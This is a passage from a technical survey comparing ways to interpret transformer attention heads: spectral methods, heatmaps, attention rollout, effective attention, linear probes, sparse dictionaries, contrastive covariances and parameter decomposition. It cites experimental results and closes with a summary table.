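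When the LapEigvals experiment was repeated with a different model as the judge, LapEigvals scored 0.892 on TriviaQA, very close to the original 0.889, so the basic result replicates. A classifier trained on the Token Difference Operator's eigenvalues scored slightly lower on TriviaQA (0.873) but higher on TruthfulQA (0.845 against 0.810 for LapEigvals).

### Flagging an error and explaining it

Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a detector flags the answer as wrong. If the detector keeps working on new questions, it is useful even if nobody knows why it works. To explain the error, we would have to find what made the model write "Sydney", change it, and see whether the answer changes as expected. Elhelo and Geva ran this kind of test on correct answers by ablating the heads that link countries to capitals.

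None of these detectors comes with such a test. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations arise from bottlenecks in the flow of information. One could test this by moving attention towards tokens that received little of it and checking whether the model's answer improves, but they only trained a classifier. Dahlem and colleagues describe their results as associational. Their models only processed responses that came with the benchmark, so the attention patterns can't have caused the errors in those responses.

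SAUQ measures attention while the model writes. But Viganò and colleagues acknowledge that a collapse in one head doesn't necessarily mean the whole model has lost information, because their analysis leaves out the residual stream and the MLPs.

Some errors may also leave no trace in attention. If a model never learned a fact, every head can attend to the right words and the answer will still be wrong. Dahlem and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the weak results on TruthfulQA. However, the TruthfulQA responses have a median length of only 10 tokens, which may be too short for spectral features to work.

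## How do spectral explanations compare with heatmaps, probes and learned decompositions?

Unlike most other explanations of attention, the spectrum of a weight matrix requires no data and is unique, apart from ties. But without data, it can't show which directions matter on real text. Heatmaps, linear probes and learned decompositions all use the model's activity on text, but most of them don't give a fully unique answer. We can compare these methods by what they take as input, whether they need data, whether their answers are unique, whether interventions support those answers, and how they fail.

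### Attention heatmaps

A heatmap shows a head's attention matrix $A$ for one text, with darker cells for larger weights. Each head has exactly one heatmap per text, but it is unclear whether a dark cell means that a token mattered for the model's answer.

Two papers from 2019 disagreed about whether an attention heatmap explains a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied mainly recurrent networks with one attention layer, on tasks such as classifying reviews. Attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. For individual texts, they also searched for other attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found weights very different from the originals. They argued that a heatmap can't be the explanation of a prediction if a very different heatmap can accompany the same prediction.

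Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model computes its attention weights from its parameters, while the search chose new weights freely for every text, so finding an alternative proves little. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions while attending differently, which was harder. They also found that uniform attention did about as well as learned attention on some datasets, so those datasets can't settle the question. When they gave the learned weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, these weights helped it more than the adversarial ones did.

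Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation has to be unique. I think it doesn't if we only ask what the model used. Someone who came by bus still came by bus, even if they could have taken the train. But only an intervention can show that a dark cell in a heatmap had much effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers moved from visualising heads to intervening on them.

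A transformer also has many layers, so one heatmap shows only one step. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the identity for the skip connection, and multiplies the layers:

$$R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1, \qquad \hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 (A_\ell + I)$$

Suppose that in the first layer token 2 attends only to token 1 and token 3 attends only to itself, and that in the second layer token 3 attends only to token 2. Rollout then gives token 3 a weight of 0.25 on token 1, which it never attended to directly. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matched the effect of blanking out input words better than raw attention did. But rollout fixes the skip connection's share at one half and, like Li's products of attention matrices, leaves out the values and the MLPs.

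### The part of a heatmap that cancels

A head's value vectors form a table $V$ with one row per token, and the head's output before $W_O$ is $AV$. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers each, so with 128 tokens there are at least 64 independent ways to combine the rows of $V$ and get zero. Adding the weights of any such combination to a row of $A$ changes the heatmap but not the output.

For example, suppose three tokens have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3. A head that attends only to the second token outputs 2, and so does a head that splits its attention equally between the first and third.

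Brunner and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the part of the attention weights that cancels when multiplied by the value matrix $V$, and called the rest effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it by subtracting each attention row's projection onto the directions that cancel, which are the left singular vectors of $V$ with singular value zero. If a token's value vector is exactly zero, its effective weight is zero too, however much attention it receives.

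They fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and compared the two kinds of heatmap, using an automatic classifier to sort them by shape. In a vertical pattern, most tokens attend to the same token, typically the separator that BERT places between sentences. In a block pattern, tokens attend within their own sentence.

| Task | Vertical, standard | Vertical, effective | Block, standard | Block, effective |
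|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |

In four of the five tasks, block patterns mostly replaced the vertical ones. In the last layer, attention also moved from the separator token and punctuation to nouns, verbs and pronouns, though sentiment was again an exception. Attention to BERT's classification token hardly changed. These results support the earlier warning that attention sinks look more important in a heatmap than they are.

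The exact percentages are less certain because the classifier learned from 400 ordinary heatmaps, which never contain negative weights, while effective attention can. The published standard figures for RTE and QNLI are also identical in four of five categories, which may be a copying error.

Effective attention doesn't show where the head attended, either. In the three-token example, the head that attends only to the second token has effective weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. The largest is on the third token, which the head did not attend to. Of all the sets of weights that give the same output, effective attention is the one with the smallest sum of squares, but no test of the output can distinguish it from the others. It also depends on the length of the input. With fewer than 64 tokens, usually nothing cancels, while with 10,000 tokens, at least 9,936 of the 10,000 dimensions of the attention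 weights do.

A simpler correction multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. Sun and Marasović note that Kobayashi and colleagues did this in 2020 and found small contributions from the separator, as with effective attention. But they also found small contributions from the classification token, which were large when measured with effective attention.

### Linear probes

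A linear probe tests whether we can read a chosen property from the residual stream. We collect stream vectors $x$, label each one (say, as a noun or a verb), and fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{noun}) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

matches the labels. High accuracy on new examples means that the property is linearly decodable.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. A probe with 768 coordinates can fit any labelling of up to 769 vectors, unless the vectors are specially arranged. Testing on new sentences doesn't fully solve this, because the same words occur again. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore give every word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 1 and "run" always 0. A probe can only do well on this control task by memorising words. If it scores 97% on real labels and 92%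 on random ones, most of its accuracy could come from memorisation.

Control tasks check the probe, but they can't show whether the model uses the property. The residual stream carries information forward even when no later layer uses it. If an early head uses the tense of a verb and nothing later does, a probe could still read the tense from the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction there would not change the output. Only an ablation like this can show that the tense is no longer used.

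A probe looks for a direction that matches a property a person has named, so it can find something the model ignores. A singular vector is a direction that someone has to interpret afterwards, and it may rarely occur in text. The weights can help check a probe's result. A head in GPT-2 reads values from only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so if $W_V w$ is zero for the probe's direction $w$, the head can't carry anything along $w$. Trained error detectors based on attention spectra are also probes, with eigenvalues as their input, so they too can find something the model ignores.

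### A spectrum, a screen and an ablation

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a single-author preprint, combines an unsupervised spectrum with a pattern that a person chooses, and then tests the result by ablation. (There is no trained linear probe. "Probe" is the name of a retrieval task.)

In the first step, Xu collects a head's output at one position over about 2,000 prompts and computes the effective rank from the singular values, using the formula that Fernando and Guitchounts applied to Jacobians. This effective rank is 1 if the output always points along the same line and higher if the direction varies with the text. Xu adds up how far it exceeds 1 throughout training and ranks the heads by this total. In the second step, Xu screens all heads for a pattern, such as an induction head's. In the third, Xu removes the selected heads and compares the damage with that from removing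 random heads in the same layers.

The method works best in a model with 51 million parameters that Xu trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. As the model learned this, the effective rank of four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to above 20, which identified them without labels. Removing these four heads afterwards cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect.

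The results of a second training run were less clear. Spectral analysis picked out four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. But removing the four first-layer heads from the first run cut it to 25%, although the analysis hadn't picked out any of them in this model. Xu reports no control with random first-layer heads for the second run, so either removing any four first-layer heads would do similar damage or the analysis missed half of the mechanism.

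In larger models, the screen, a simple statistic read directly from attention, again did better than the spectral ranking at finding induction heads. In Pythia-410M, eleven heads strongly show the induction pattern, but only three of them were among the 30 highest in the spectral ranking. Removing the top six heads by spectrum lowered accuracy on an induction test from 3.7% to 2.1%, while removing the eleven from the screen lowered it to zero. Xu calls the spectrum a general sign of specialisation that can't identify the heads for a particular task.

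When accuracy starts this low, removing heads can't reduce it much further. In Pythia-1B, accuracy started at 4% and ranged from 0.65% to 36% after the removal of nine different random sets of heads, so some random ablations greatly improved performance. Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads in three models do identifiable specialised work. But the classification covered only the top 21% of heads in each model's spectral ranking, and most of those fitted some category, so the figure could hardly have been very different.

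### Dictionaries of features

Singular vectors have to be perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder drops this requirement and writes each stream vector as

$$x \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k, \qquad f_k \ge 0$$

where the $d_k$ are directions in a dictionary with many more entries than the stream has dimensions. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_k$, so that only a few are active at once. If three features lie 120 degrees apart and usually occur separately, the dictionary can recover all three.

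A learned decomposition depends on the training text and the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. The decomposition also leaves an error term, which may contain something important. For MLPs, a dictionary may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Queries and keys have no comparable neurons, because their coordinates are largely arbitrary.

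Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study at Anthropic, use features to explain attention scores. If we substitute the sums for both tokens into the score formula, we get

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{terms with errors}$$

Each term pairs a dictionary feature of the query's token with one of the key's token. With 50 active features at each position there are 2,500 terms, whereas the singular vectors of a GPT-2 head give only 64. Singular vectors simplify the matrix, because each input direction pairs with exactly one other. A dictionary instead simplifies the description of the text, using only a few active features at a time. This produces many more pairs, but both features in each pair may already have a name.

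For example, one head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" in a poem back to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head does induction on sounds instead of words, which would be very hard to find from a list of singular values.

### Contrasts that a person chooses

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still use singular vectors, but they take them from data. Suppose we want to know how a head recognises fruit when a prompt asks for the fruits in a list. We average the product $q k^\top$ over keys that belong to fruits, do the same for the other items, and subtract:

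$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ then give the directions in query space and key space that carry the contrast. The method requires no training, but a person has to choose the contrast and hold everything else constant.

In small attention heads with known features, the method found the right number of dimensions unless the features needed more dimensions than the head had.

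In Llama 3.1 8B, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Lee and colleagues swapped the components of two items' keys within this five-dimensional space. Attention partly shifted from one item to the other, much more than after a swap in a random five-dimensional space. They also studied prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", where a head has to find the right box. Usually two or three directions encoded the order in which the items appeared, and nine or ten encoded which item it was. Swapping the components in both sets of directions moved most of the attention.

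These are good interventions on attention, and the order experiment tested on items that weren't used to compute $\Delta C$. But they don't show how the model's answers change. Subspaces for different features can also overlap, in which case the part of a score we attribute to each depends on which we subtract first.

Some of the method's results also depend on the choice of coordinates. If we change a head's private coordinates by a matrix $G$, then $\Delta C$ becomes $G\,\Delta C\,G^{-1}$. Its exact rank, eigenvalues and trace stay the same, but its singular values and the angles between directions can change. The trace is the average score of matching tokens minus that of non-matching ones. RoPE restricts $G$, so the problem is smaller in Llama, but it doesn't disappear.

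### Splitting the weights by what they do

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study led by the company Goodfire, decompose the weights themselves. As in a singular value decomposition, each matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

but the vectors need not be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out.

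Infinitely many sums like this exist, so training has to choose one. A second network predicts how important each piece is for each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by some number between $g$ and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ has to stay, while a piece with $g = 0$ can stay, shrink or disappear. The model's output should remain the same in every case. The full objective is

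$$\mathcal L = \beta_1 \mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal L_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes when an adversary or a random draw chooses the multipliers. The next two penalise pieces for being important and for how often they are important. The last term keeps $\Delta$ small.

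The adversary is used to catch pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, and with a weaker test, both might appear unimportant. An adversary would remove only one, which changes the score by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An average token needed 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use. With only the important pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a considerable drop in quality that left it about as good as the original model after 8% to 12% of its training. In the adversarial test, the divergence from the original output was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for bad multipliers, but 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but supposedly unimportant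 pieces can still ruin the output in some combinations.

For attention, the query pieces and key pieces combine in pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^\top R(i-j)\, u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

The middle factor shows how the pair's contribution changes with distance, which the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ in a RoPE model do not show. The second layer used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 possible pairs. One query piece responds to forms of "to be" and, when paired with a key piece for "it", detects phrases such as "it is".

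Another pair is important on almost every token, interacts most strongly at short distances, and has large weights in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed its query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, and removing any other query piece had no comparable effect. So the previous-token behaviour in this layer comes from a pair that several heads share, even though one head shows it most clearly. Computing a spectrum for each head separately would split this mechanism across heads.

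Changing the private coordinates inside a head by $G$ also causes no problem for the objective, because the pieces change along with the weights and every masked version of the model gives the same output as before. The decomposition still isn't guaranteed to be unique, but the number of pieces in use is more stable than in a dictionary. When the number available rose from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. For transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate an MLP, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

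These studies don't establish which method better explains the same head. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their pieces with transcoders, and Lee and colleagues compare their subspaces with random ones. Franco, Rohr and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They found that descriptions of singular-vector signals were somewhat less accurate than descriptions of autoencoder features, but the two were tested on different data. A fair test would take one well-known head, such as 9.6 in GPT-2 small, and count how many terms each method needs to preserve the head's attention on new text.

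### Large weights that never matter

Interpreting weights without data assumes that large weights are important. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices to get the direct effect of every token on every other token's score, and did the same for positions, attention and a transcoder's features. This gave 331 million "virtual weights".

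The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has is harmful. Such interference weights arise because thousands of tokens and features have to share 256 dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied them earlier in simpler networks, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

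A large weight can survive training if it hardly affects the predictions. Turner and colleagues estimate a weight's effect from how much it changes the output probabilities. If a weight adds $a$ to the score of a token with probability $p$, the estimate is

$$\tfrac12\, a^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.000002 when $a = 2$ and $p = 0.000001$, and 0.02 when $a = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$. The second weight is a quarter the size of the first but has 10,000 times the effect. Correcting the first weight would barely reduce the training loss, because other parts of the model already make that token very unlikely.

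Large weights are sometimes helpful, as with one feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights pointed to parts of Chinese characters. But across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest estimated effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, far less than removing the same number of the smallest weights.

Reading a single matrix can also mislead. One feature responds to line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. Position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancels them, so a spectrum of either path alone would include structure that mostly disappears when the two are added.

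Turner and colleagues didn't test singular vectors, but the same problem should apply, because a singular value measures the size of a piece of the matrix, not how much the model uses it. This fits the earlier finding that small singular values often contribute most to a score. Their results also suggest that data can help only so much. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter might leave more than 100 million weights to explain in a model with 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that progress requires better coordinates.

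### Heads that do more than one task shows

Data from only one task can mislead too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head on a broad range of text. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known for measuring line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. The activations for these three behaviours form separate clusters.

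A correct label can still be incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the heatmaps nor the feature pairs had shown.

Another head appears to find whatever content the model is about to repeat. It had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were questions of that kind. Names for singular directions could be too narrow in the same way if they are based only on indirect object identification.

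A third head attends less between things that belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities and wrongly said all were in one country, it attended more from the country's name to the one foreign city than to any of the others. Countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream (an average cosine of 0.17), but the average cosine between the head's queries and keys for them is −0.47. This resembles the GPT-2 head whose negative eigenvalues keep "red" from attending to "red".

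On ordinary text, this pattern was hard to see. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with an attention weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08. Neither the tokens nor this head's weights would have been enough to explain the 0.87.

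Several learned dictionaries describe an attention layer with features that each write a single direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits behaviours that write many directions, such as copying, into many separate features. Eigenvalues can describe copying more compactly. If a head copies everything it reads with a gain of 3, all the nonzero eigenvalues of its $W_{OV}$ are 3, and that one number replaces separate features for copying "cat", "dog" and so on. But a head whose nonzero eigenvalues are all 3 doesn't necessarily copy what it reads, as the near-projections showed.

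### The methods side by side

| Method | What it reads | Needs text? | Unique answer? | Support from interventions | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of fixed weights | $W_{QK}$ or $W_{OV}$ | No | Yes | Little | Miss conversions between features and don't predict which heads are critical |
| Singular vectors of fixed weights | $W_{QK}$ or $W_{OV}$ | No | Yes, except for ties | Some, on narrow tasks | Mix overlapping features and include unused directions |
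| Heatmap | $A$ | Yes | Yes, for each text | Mixed | Makes sinks look important |
| Attention rollout | $A$ in every layer | Yes | Yes, after fixing the skip connection's share | Agrees better than raw attention with removing words | Ignores values and MLPs |
| Effective attention | $A$ and the values | Yes | Yes, by convention | None possible from the output alone | Can give weight to tokens the head ignored |
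| Linear probe | Stream vectors and labels | Yes, with labels | Depends on labels and training | None without a separate test | Finds information the model doesn't use |
| Spectral ranking of head outputs | Outputs over training | Yes | Yes, for a given set of prompts | Strong in one small model, weaker in larger ones | Misses heads that matter for the task |
| Sparse dictionary | Stream vectors | Yes, a lot | No | Some, on individual examples | Splits features and leaves an error term |
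| Contrastive covariances | Queries and keys | Yes, in matched groups | For a given contrast and coordinates | Swaps move attention | Miss anything nobody thought to contrast |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights and model outputs | Yes, a lot | Not guaranteed | Ablation is part of training | Some combinations of "unimportant" pieces ruin the output |
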